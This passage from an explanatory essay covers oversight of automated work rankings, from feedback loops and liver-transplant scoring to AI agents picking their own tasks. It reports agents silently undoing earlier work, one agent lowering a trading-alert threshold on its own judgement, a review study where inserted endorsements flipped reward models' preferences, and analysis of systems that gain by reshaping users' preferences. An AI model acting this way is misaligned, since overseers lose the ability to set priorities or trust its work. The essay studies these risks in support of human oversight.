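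This was a search for the most damaging rewrites, so random rewording would do less damage. Even before the rewording, the models ordered only 53% to 64% of the pairs correctly. Some rewrites also arguably change more than the wording. In one, a sympathetic reply about drinking begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", which a person might well like less.

The researchers also tried a cruder trick, adding a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one, such as a sentence calling it helpful and safe. This flipped 33% to 76% of the correct preferences. This trick is more worrying for a work queue because staff who discover that "critical, needs immediate attention" moves their tickets up will soon write it on all of them.

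A team should test the wording of its goal in the same way. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge a robot's progress, gives each model several versions of the same instruction. It counts a "score crossing" when the model's verdict is failure under one version and success under another. A team could write five versions of its goal and count the items that are in the top ten under some versions but not others. Those items need a human decision, or at least an average over all five versions.

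### Waiting times and trial runs

Waiting times show how a ranking affects each kind of work. After priorities change to "security first", security bugs should wait less and other bugs longer, and the managers can judge whether the others are waiting too long. The average wait has to include unfinished items. If the team fixes two spelling mistakes after a week each and leaves eight others for 30 weeks, the average wait is one week for the finished items but already about 24 weeks for all ten.

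Before adopting a new ranking, the team can run it beside the old one without showing it to the people doing the work. Reviewers then need to judge only the items that appear in only one of the two top tens. Microsoft's ranking and severity order, for example, shared 79.6% of their top-ten places, so about two items on each list were different. If the software team's old and new rankings differ by the same amount, reviewers can compare two pairs of items a week, without knowing which ranking chose which item, and make 20 comparisons in ten weeks. If they prefer the new ranking's choice in 15 or more, the result is unlikely to be chance, because two equally good rankings would produce such a lead only about 2% of the time.

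A trial run can't reveal an item that both rankings place too low, so the team has to keep auditing a sample. It also can't show how people will react to the new order, so the team should keep testing after the switch.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking matches an old reference ordering but not a new one | Priorities have changed | Compare the two written statements of priorities |
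| Reviewers disagree with each other as much as with the model | The written priorities are vague | Have reviewers discuss the items they disagree on |
| Precision drops right after an update, with the same priorities | A bad update or a faulty data source | Rerun the previous version on the same queue |
| Many items contain signals that are new to the model | A new detector or a new kind of event, which Microsoft's system ignores until its next daily refit | Have people rank those items by hand |
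| Audits keep finding misplaced items of one kind | A missing feature | Ask reviewers what the model overlooked |
| Pairs that should swap places do not | The new goal has not reached the weights, or no feature measures it | Check the weights, then the items' data |
| Rewording a ticket moves it a long way | The model is responding to style | Score the facts separately from the text |
| One category waits longer and longer, though nobody decided that it should | Its weight is too low, or waiting time doesn't count | Show the managers the oldest items |
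| Audits find serious errors, but hardly anyone overrides the ranking | People follow the list without checking it | Plant errors in a training queue |

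## How a ranking can come to set the priorities itself

All these tests depend on people who judge what should come first independently of the ranking. After a year of use, the ranking has affected which items leave records, how people describe their work and what reviewers consider normal. It can then do well on every test while the organisation works towards aims that nobody chose.

### Only the work that gets done leaves records

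A model learns from items that somebody worked on. If the ranking sends people mostly to one kind of item, most new records will concern that kind, and the model may treat them as evidence that those items matter more. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop in software that decides which districts police should patrol. Officers record the crimes they discover, and the software uses those records to decide where to send the next patrols.

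The model is an urn that holds one ball per recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the only officer to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour.

If crime is equally common in both districts, the share of red balls settles at a random value, which need not be half. The probability of each value depends only on the balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely. With 609 and 379 balls, the past incident counts of two districts in Oakland, California, the first district would end up with about 62% of the patrols on average, even if both had the same crime rate.

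If the districts' crime rates differ at all, the one with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of 10% in A and 11% in B. In a simplified version of the loop, each month's 1,000 patrols are divided in proportion to the crimes found the previous month. In the first month each district gets 500 patrols, which find 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. B therefore gets 55 ÷ 105, or 52.4%, of the next month's patrols, which matches its share of the crime. But those 524 patrols find 57.6 crimes on average, while the 476 in A find 47.6, so B's share rises to 54.8%. B's extra crime is counted twice, because it brings more patrols to B and those patrols then find more crime. B's share reaches 72% after ten months and 92% after 25.

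The same can happen to the software team. A developer who fixes one hole in the login code often notices another beside it and files a ticket, while a module that nobody opens produces no tickets. A sorted list is riskier than the urn because items below the team's cut-off get no attention, whereas with the urn, the officer still visits the quieter district now and then.

Reports that don't depend on the ranking reduce the distortion. Residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, much as customers report bugs in modules that no developer has opened. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for patrols allocated using both residents' reports and officers' discoveries. With their estimated crime rates for two Oakland districts, the busier one should get 56.7% of the patrols. Under the formula, it gets about 60% if officers' discoveries carry half the weight, and about 78% if they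 carry nine tenths.

The proposed correction is to discard records in proportion to how often patrols visit a place. If B gets 90% of the patrols, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in A. In the second month of the example, this leaves about 27.4 records for B and 24.9 for A, so B's share stays at 52.4%. In simulations with the Oakland data, the uncorrected urn eventually sent every patrol to the busier district, while the corrected one settled near the right share. The correction also worked on a simulated version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changes to the program, though its predictions remained noisy.

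Dropping records wastes data. If patrols were split 90 to 10 between two areas with equal crime rates, the police would discard 82% of what they had found. Inverse propensity weighting, as used for clicks, would keep all of it. Neither method can supply records from a place that nobody visits, which is another reason for random audit samples.

A more serious limit is that the correction assumes people record what they find equally well everywhere. If officers write up every minor offence in B and overlook the same offences in A, B will still look worse after the correction. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail in that case. Even a perfect estimate of how much crime each district has would not show which crimes most deserve a patrol.

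### What submitters learn

People who want their work done will soon learn what raises its score. For example, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* describes how UK liver transplant hospitals supply the data that determine their own patients' places in the national queue. The organisation, which runs organ donation in the UK, requires hospitals to submit accurate data regularly. Any such arrangement gives submitters a reason to exaggerate, whether or not they do.

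Suppose ten of the software team's tickets are critical, and the team has time for ten. If the submitters of 15 other tickets also tick the "critical" box and the model can't tell the difference, each critical ticket has a 40% chance of getting done this week. Its submitter learns that ticking the box honestly isn't enough. Once every ticket has the label, it carries no information, so refitting the model reduces the label's weight to zero, and people look for another field that will move their tickets up the ranking.

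A ranking can change what people try to do even when no one lies about their work. A developer who notices that tickets mentioning revenue get done will start to describe her work in terms of revenue, and later she may stop proposing work that she can't describe that way. An audit of the queue won't reveal this change, because the missing tickets were never submitted, so the team has to ask people what work they have stopped proposing.

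Showing people the reasons for a score makes it easier to exaggerate, but hiding the reasons keeps honest submitters from spotting errors. For most teams it's better to show the reasons and verify a random sample of claims. The team can also draw as much of the scoring data as possible from sources that submitters can't edit, such as server logs or contract values.

### When reviewers come to agree with the list

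Corrections are meant to keep the ranking in line with people's aims, but people who work from a list every day may come to see its order as normal. This can happen in two ways, one much worse than the other.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a break-in should count for 120 points, while the ranking counts it as 40. The ranking influences her answers but not her beliefs, so she answers as if the right figure were 80, halfway between the two. The team refits the ranking to 80. After that she answers 100, then 110, and with each refit the ranking approaches her real view.

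Now suppose that months of working from the list change her mind, and she sincerely comes to believe that 80 is right. She answers 80, the team refits the ranking to 80, and she and the ranking no longer disagree. A break-in now counts for a third less than it did in her original view, although nobody decided that it should. A new colleague who learns the job from the same queue will probably think 80 is obviously right.

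She may have had good reasons for changing her mind, such as seeing that break-ins did less damage than she had feared. Her answers alone don't show whether she changed it through learning or habituation. Gmail's figures for active Priority Inbox users don't show this either, because they cover which messages people acted on, not whether their idea of importance had changed.

### Past, present or future preferences

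If a ranking can change what people want, "rank by what people want" is no longer a complete instruction. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this problem mathematically. Normally a system that plans ahead tries to maximise the sum of rewards, where one fixed function gives the reward for each step. They let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions:

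total = sum over all steps of R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

The system's actions can change a person's preferences (θ), so someone has to choose which θ to judge each step by before deciding which behaviour is best. In one example, Alice asks an assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food, so her earlier and later preferences conflict. In another, Bob would hate to see a conspiracy theory, but seeing one would change his preferences so that he enjoyed later ones. The first scores −100 by his current preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that adds up Bob's rewards, each judged by his preferences at the time, will therefore show him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead.

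Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose. Each has an equivalent for a work queue:

| Whose judgement counts | What this means for a queue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Keep using the values that managers approved in January | Ignores later changes of mind, and can lock people into their early preferences |
| The person at each moment | Judge each week's order by what people want that week | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
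| The person at the end | Judge the whole year's order by what people think in December | Rewards changing their minds by any means before then |
| The person they would have become without the system | Use the views of a group that works without the ranking | Gives up improvements that the system could bring, and may still cause harmful influence |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Allow only orders that leave people's views as they would have been | May allow almost nothing |
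| The person now, ignoring all later steps | Choose the best order for this week alone | Can still influence people, and plans less well |
| One version that somebody picks as correct | Use values from a named authority | Somebody has to justify the pick |
| Every version at once | Adopt an order only if each version rates it at least as highly as having no ranking | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

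Using January's values gives the system nothing to gain by changing the standard it is judged against, but it can lock a person into the preferences he had then. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep feeding them to him, and will draw him back if he loses interest. Retraining from time to time may not help, because a locked-in person, like the reviewer who settled at 80 points, will confirm the preference.

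Having the system plan only a short way ahead doesn't remove the problem either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts attention today but reduces trust later, an effect a short-sighted system doesn't account for. A queue that always offers developers quick, pleasant jobs would be similar.

These small invented examples prove that each choice can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does. Most work queues also carry less risk than Bob's system. A program that fits weights to answers can change people's minds by accident, but it doesn't plan to. The incentive to change them appears when a team tunes its ranking over months to get fewer overrides or higher satisfaction scores, because a ranking can achieve both by making people stop objecting.

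The last row of the table, "No ranking", is a useful baseline for a queue. It usually means first come, first served, which is easy to beat. A team can compute whether its new order does better than first come, first served under both January's values and December's. If it does, the managers have no reason to prefer having no ranking under either set of values, although the two sets may still differ on which order is best. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no formula seems able to settle such a disagreement without a value judgement. For an organisation, the question is then who has the authority to make that judgement.

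### A value judgement in the queue for livers

People in the UK have argued publicly for years about a value judgement of this kind. Until 2018, livers from deceased donors went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the score that replaced this system for most patients. They built one model of how long patients survive on the waiting list and another of how long they survive after a transplant. They then simulated who would receive livers under each model alone and under a benefit score that combines the two.

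The three versions serve different aims. A queue can prioritize the patients likely to die soonest without a liver, those likely to live longest with one, or those who would gain the most time from one. The UK chose the third aim. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant says the purpose is to give each liver to the patient most likely to benefit. It expected the scheme to produce more years of life from the same organs and fewer deaths on the list.

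"Benefit" also has to be measured over a set period. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, explains that the score covers the next five years because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often starts in early adulthood. The organisations object that the five-year limit understates what younger patients gain.

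Whoever sets the time limit for counting survival is also deciding between younger and older patients. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live on average for 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, while a 62-year-old would live for 1.5 without and 4.2 with. Over five years the younger patient gains 1.2 years and the older one 2.7, so the older patient comes first. But if the younger patient would live for 30 more years with a transplant and five without, and the older one for 12 and two, their lifetime gains are 25 and ten years, and the order reverses. The five-year limit has some justification, since long-range predictions are less reliable and a longer limit would move the disadvantage to older patients.

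The early results were mixed in this way. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within three months of joining the list fell from 6% in the 39 months before the scheme to 4% in the 39 months after. It didn't fall among patients aged 26 to 39 or those with the most common form of liver cancer. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the score caused any of this. The website agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. That gap alone doesn't show unfairness, because younger patients may be in less immediate danger.

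A modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which PSC Support quotes, is harder to explain away. It found that the score predicted more benefit for older patients, including some not ill enough to qualify for the list, than for many younger patients with very urgent disease. The patient organisations also point out that the score leaves out quality of life. One patient described a wait of more than three years to them as existing rather than living.

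Officials first answered that the service has to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible. The service then adjusted the score to help the cancer patients and began a full review. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft report of September 2025 recommended that the score no longer use age as an unadjusted variable, that a measure of need include quality of life, and that patients and doctors have a tool for calculating scores. The report also noted that there was no validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

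In December 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the changes. Rowe, who had been one of the critics, had co-written *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues, 2023), which followed up a letter in *The Lancet* that had called some of the score's output implausible.

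Agreed changes were not always made. According to PSC Support, adjustments recommended by the scheme's own advisers had still not been made more than five years later. It asks for computer systems that can keep up with such changes.

### Who may change the aims, and who can object

Patients who lose out under a score rarely vote on it. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, the liver group's voting members include two clinicians from each transplant centre. The British Liver Trust, a charity, says the review's recommendations go to the medical director and senior managers. Patients traditionally had a voice through annual meetings and subgroups, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Liver Patient Group*. That has changed somewhat. Manas reports in a bulletin that every organ group now has patient partners, who must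 be present for a quorum.

The week's work has a fixed number of places, so every item added pushes another out. If assigning a higher value to a break-in gives security six of the software team's ten places instead of two, four other items have to wait. The managers should see those four items before they approve the change, and the people waiting for them should be told, because otherwise the managers will get feedback only from those who gained.

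When someone complains that their item has dropped in the ranking, the right response depends on the reason, as it does with overrides. If the data are right but the score misses something, a reviewer can grant an exception. If the complaint is about the ranking's aim, an exception for one item would hide the disagreement.

UNOS's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* describes how American transplant programmes can request such exceptions when the standard score doesn't reflect how urgently a patient needs a liver, and can appeal if the board refuses. The British review recommended a process for appealing a patient's priority. PSC Support wants this introduced at once, and argues that people can't use an appeal unless they can see and understand their score.

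Appeals shouldn't go straight into the model as training data. People who appeal tend to have time, confidence or a determined doctor, so a model fitted to successful appeals would learn to favour them. The team can instead count appeals by type of item and review the aim when similar ones cluster.

### What EU law requires

The law will require human oversight of some rankings. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

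These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These include recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and border control, as the law firm Cobalt notes. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, listed in Annex I, the duties start in August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

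Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. A queue that assigns work to each developer based on past performance could therefore qualify, though an ordinary bug queue isn't listed.

Article 14 mainly protects against bad individual outputs. An organisation can meet much of it by letting a reviewer reverse any single decision, but she may reverse none because her own priorities have come to match the ranking's. The article also doesn't determine who may set the aims, so an organisation could comply fully and still have a ranking whose priorities nobody chose.

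### The case for an explicit ranking

People who prioritize work without a model have most of these problems too. A police dispatcher who sends patrols wherever officers recently made arrests creates the same loop as the software. Managers give in to the customer who phones most often, and new staff pick up the habits of old ones. Radiologists picked scans by fee, and analysts given the same evidence about the same software flaws barely agreed on how serious they were. Before 2018, a liver patient's chances depended partly on geography.

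An explicit ranking makes some of these faults easier to find and correct. Ensign and colleagues' remedy works only if the police know how likely each district was to get a patrol, which they can record if a program assigns patrols but can't tell from a dispatcher's habits. Attia and colleagues could study the effect of age on liver offers because they had a formula to analyse, whereas nobody could have rerun thousands of private decisions in transplant centres with the patients' ages changed.

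This advantage depends on people being able to inspect the formula. PSC Support reports that the review traced criticism of the liver score to its complexity and lack of full transparency. Leaving some decisions outside the ranking can also help. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* confirms that livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped still go to centres rather than to named patients. PSC Support calls this a lifeline, because doctors can use these livers for patients whose scores leave them waiting. However, a patient whom a centre passes over can't easily find out why.

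On balance, an explicit ranking whose aims have a named owner is better than either private judgement or a ranking that nobody may question. The main danger is that people treat its order as a finding about what matters.

### Matching safeguards to risks

No single safeguard covers all of these problems, and some don't help with the problem people adopt them to solve. For example, having people approve each decision does little to protect against a gradual change in their views.

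| Risk | Safeguard | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Only items near the top produce records | Give some places each week to randomly chosen items, and weight records by each item's chance of selection | Records that were biased when people made them |
| Submitters exaggerate | Use facts they can't edit, and verify a random sample of claims | Work that people no longer submit |
| Reviewers adopt the ranking's order | Keep their answers from before the launch, and ask people who don't use the list | Whether a changed view reflects habit or experience |
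| The program gains by changing people's minds | Don't tune it for fewer overrides or higher satisfaction | Influence that happens by accident |
| Aims change without authority | Name an owner, and log each change with the items that dropped | An owner who chooses badly |
| People lose their place without knowing why | Show them the score and its reasons, with a route for each kind of complaint | People who never complain |

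Managers' answers from before the launch are the only safeguard that a team can't add later. Before the software team switches its ranking on, each manager should judge perhaps 30 pairs of written cases and put a figure on how much a break-in matters to her. This takes about an hour. If she gives a different figure two years later, the team can show her the old one and ask what changed her mind.

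## AI agents that choose their own work

In nearly every case so far, people did the work, so the harm from a wrong priority was limited to what they could get done before somebody objected. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor. Developers have begun to let agents find and rank tasks as well.

Suppose the software team hands its queue to agents that finish 145 changes a week, a rate one developer has reported for a real product. The agents clear the 200 old bugs in about ten days. But they also file a ticket for every fault they notice while working, so the queue refills with the kinds of faults agents tend to notice, much as police records fill with crimes from the districts that officers patrol. If the managers change their priorities and the ranking takes a week to reflect the change, agents will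 have made 145 changes under the old priorities, whereas people would have made ten.

People's judgements also become a small part of the record. At ten comparisons a week, reviewers produce 520 a year, while the agents complete 7,540 tasks. A model that learns from both gets 94% of its data from the agents' choices, so the team should fit its ranking only to the reviewers' comparisons.

### The Kitchen Loop

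*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes agents that maintain two products of Almanak, a trading software company. One product is a toolkit for writing automated trading strategies, and the other alerts traders to market events. In each round, an agent picks something a customer might do with the product, tries it and writes up what breaks. Agents turn the faults into prioritized tickets and fix the most urgent. Other AI models review each fix before the program merges it into the product, and a test suite then checks that everything still works. Over seven weeks and at least 285 rounds, the agents merged at least 1,094 changes.

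Agents spend a fixed 30% of their rounds on single features, 50% on combinations of features, and 20% on things the product can't do yet, where the result is a report on what is missing. Some limit of this kind is necessary because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190, so an agent told to test everything would soon test little but combinations. The split limits only what agents try, not what they fix. Roy says most new bugs turn up in combinations, so combinations may account for well over half of the merged changes. Roy leaves it to others to test the hypothesis that this split finds more bugs than choosing at random.

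People and agents file tickets in the same list. An agent looking for work takes the most urgent unblocked ticket, without knowing who filed it. It doesn't override a priority a person has set. This equal treatment favours whoever files more. If managers file 10 urgent tickets in a week, agents file 90, and there is time for only 50, the managers can expect about five of theirs to get done.

Some pauses are automatic. The agents stop looking for new work when more than ten changes are waiting to be merged, and resume when fewer than five remain. If they complete nothing for ten rounds, the program switches to monitoring and alerts a person. This happened on the alert service when every remaining ticket needed a change to the other product's code. Encouragingly, the loop recommended stopping instead of inventing work. Repeated test failures can also halt it, but a gradual decline in quality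 only produces a warning, and no pause depends on whether the tickets matter.

Roy estimates that people spend 30 to 60 minutes a week on the system once the loop runs smoothly, mainly specifying what the product should do and curating tickets. The paper doesn't state whether this covers one product or both. Each product received roughly 145 to 150 merged changes a week, so people spend 12–25 seconds per change if the estimate covers one product, or 6–12 seconds if it covers both. The estimate also excludes the time people spent intervening when something went wrong. Nobody can evaluate a change in 25 seconds, so people can steer this system only through the specification and the tickets they write.

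### What passing the tests doesn't show

Roy reports no regressions, meaning that the test suite found no case in which a merged change broke something that had worked. But people most often intervened because agents had silently undone earlier work when combining conflicting edits. A person had to notice the problem, and the tests apparently missed some of these cases.

The agent that builds a new feature also writes instructions for trying it out, and a second agent follows them without seeing the code. In that respect, the check is stricter than most tests. Roy introduced it after an agent built a service that passed 38 tests and then failed every job it accepted.

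But even a perfect test of this kind shows only that the product does what somebody specified. Roy lists business results of more than 50 new features, more than 200 bugs found before they reached customers, 70% more tests, and an increase from about 5% to 50% in the share of 1,800 combinations tested. None of these figures measures whether customers use what the agents built. Roy ranks the combinations by risk, but the coverage figure gives a combination that nobody uses the same weight as a popular one.

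A repair can also change a priority without anyone noticing. Part of the alert service looks for price gaps between markets that a trader could exploit. After it found none in two consecutive runs, an agent lowered the minimum profit for an alert from 1% to 0.1%. The agent had a good factual reason, since real price gaps were far too small to meet the old minimum. But setting the minimum also means deciding which opportunities deserve a trader's attention, which is a value judgement. Testing that alerts now appear doesn't show whether traders want them.

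Asking other AI models whether a task is worth doing hasn't solved this. Roy had models from different companies debate 23 questions about design and strategy, and no debate ended with advice against building something. Roy calls this a structural bias toward action and now requires the models to argue against building before they go ahead, but gives no results for the new rule. The paper also advises against using the loop where success is a matter of taste. By that standard, agents shouldn't settle priorities either, because no test can show whether a break-in is as bad as losing twelve customers.

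### Producing faster than customers can answer

Many software teams have a product owner, who decides what the team builds and in what order. Steghöfer (2026), in *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer*, interviewed eight of them between December 2025 and April 2026 at XITASO, a German software company with 240 employees. Seven used AI tools to tidy their lists of planned work, for example by splitting large tasks or finding duplicates. One cut the time to turn a spreadsheet into a task list from eight hours to two. But the product owners still set priorities and estimated effort by hand, because the tools did neither reliably.

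One product owner pointed out that customer feedback can't be sped up at will, and Steghöfer concludes that someone who works faster than feedback arrives can commit a team to the wrong requirements sooner than before. If a customer comments every two weeks, a team that finishes ten tasks a week builds 20 between comments, while agents working at the Kitchen Loop's speed build about 290, all of which could rest on one misunderstanding. In one case at XITASO, an AI tool wrote a task on the assumption that users had to register every time they logged in.

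AI can also remove chances for people to object to a task. One product owner used an agent with access to the source code to work out the technical details of tasks, which previously required a conversation with developers. This saves time, but a developer in that conversation might have said that the task wasn't worth doing.

The study is small. Steghöfer chose product owners who already used AI, holds a senior post at the company, and analysed the interviews alone. The tools helped people write tasks but mostly didn't carry them out. The finding about customers probably applies even more strongly to agents that do both.

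### When people have to review the work

People can review what agents produce as a safeguard, but at half an hour each, reviewing 145 changes a week would take 72.5 hours, or about two full-time reviewers. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use queueing theory to show that tasks may wait longer for attention when people have to review AI output, even if AI reduces the average human time per task.

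In their main example, a task takes people an hour on average without AI, and the time varies little. With AI, a person reviews each draft for half an hour. In 15% of cases an error slips through and later costs another 2.3 hours on average, so the overall average is 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours. When tasks arrive at random, the average time before someone starts on a task is

wait = arrival rate × average squared time ÷ (2 × (1 − arrival rate × average time))

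Squaring gives long tasks extra weight, because one long repair delays everything behind it. The average squared time is 1.10 without AI and 1.63 with it. The formula gives these results, in hours:

| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait without AI | Wait with AI | Wait plus work without AI | Wait plus work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
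| 0.9 | 4.95 | 3.11 | 5.95 | 3.96 |
| 1.0 | No limit | 5.42 | No limit | 6.27 |

AI lengthens the wait when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. Above that rate, people working without AI are so close to overload that saving time on each task matters more. The harm in this example is slight, though, because AI never delays the average task by more than about a minute when the work itself is counted.

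Self-directed agents create a bigger problem because they can raise the arrival rate, which is fixed in the model. If they double it from 0.5 to 1.0 tasks an hour, the wait for a reviewer rises from 43 minutes to almost five and a half hours. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, the queue grows without limit.

Reviewers under this pressure also have reason to check less. In the model, a reviewer looks at a draft only if the chance of an error exceeds

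threshold = cost of the delay from an extra hour of review ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

Longer queues raise the threshold, much as they did in the question-answering system that Saketos and colleagues studied. In one illustration, the threshold rises from 11% to 33% as risky drafts become more common, so reviewers let through drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of containing an error.

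Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the theory and did not measure a workplace. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said that human code review became its bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That fits Bartolucci and Vivo's model, in which reviewers are scarce, but it doesn't show that waits grew or that checks became weaker.

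### Who sets priorities at the AI laboratories

AI companies now use agents for much of their own research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Its research organisation uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every eight-hour day of human work. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

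OpenAI also found that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce). This is weak evidence about who decides what to work on, because dropping a line of research takes one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may run to thousands of lines.

Using a different measure, Anthropic reported the same month that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the next level, an AI system would also identify the problem and decide what work it required. Anthropic says Claude has not reached that level in any area the company measured.

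A high-level prompt leaves many priorities open. An agent told to make training runs more reliable has to decide which failures to tackle first, and the person who wrote the prompt may never see the alternatives. People see few of these choices. Anthropic's automated monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, and people received about 50 cases a week. The company designed the monitors to catch threats, so they would presumably allow a harmless but pointless experiment.

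Both companies measured themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. For now, the only evidence outsiders have that people set the priorities comes from the companies themselves.

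### Controls for fast agents

Weekly comparisons and quarterly reviews suit a team that finishes ten tasks a week. A team that uses agents also needs to limit how much the agents can do before a person has to make a decision. The Kitchen Loop shows that a program can pause itself, but Roy did not test limits on what agents may choose, so the case for the following controls rests mostly on reasoning.

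If the team limits work per category, it should count finished changes rather than attempts, because the split of attempts across categories can differ greatly from the split of results. It could reserve 50 of the 145 weekly places for tickets filed by people, so that tickets filed by agents can't crowd them out. The agent that files a ticket shouldn't also choose its category, since it could pick whichever has room.

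Limiting one category of work tends to move work into others. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power allocated to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. The restriction concerned only Astra, so this shift didn't make it a failure. But if the software team limits cosmetic fixes to reduce its reviewers' workload, agents may send them other work instead. The team therefore also needs an overall limit, ideally on the number of changes that no person has looked at. With a limit of 30, agents would stop after about a day and a half unless somebody checked their work.

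A mandate is permission to work towards a stated aim, such as "reduce crashes when exporting reports". It should expire after a set number of changes as well as on a set date. Between quarterly reviews, a human team would finish about 130 tasks, whereas agents would finish nearly 1,900. If the mandate expired after 130 changes, managers would review the aim after just over six days. Agents could then finish what they had started but begin nothing new until a manager renewed the mandate. The renewal request should list what the agents did and which tickets waited while they did it, since managers are likely to approve a bare "continue?" without thinking.

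**Approval for new kinds of task.** Agents can keep fixing crashes without asking each time, but a person should approve the first task of any new kind, such as adding a feature or a source of data. A person should also approve any change to the tests or the ranking, and the thresholds for what is worth someone's attention, such as the minimum profit for a trading alert. In the Kitchen Loop, a natural point for approval is between the report on a missing feature and the decision to build it. Building it commits the agents to more than one task, because an eleventh feature, for example, adds ten new pairs of features to test.

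Approval requests must be rare enough for managers to read each one. At ten minutes each, Roy's 30 to 60 minutes a week would cover only three to six requests, with no time left for anything else. If more requests arrive than the managers can consider, the new tasks should wait while agents continue with approved work. If tasks could proceed because nobody had answered, agents would set the most priorities in the weeks when managers were busiest.
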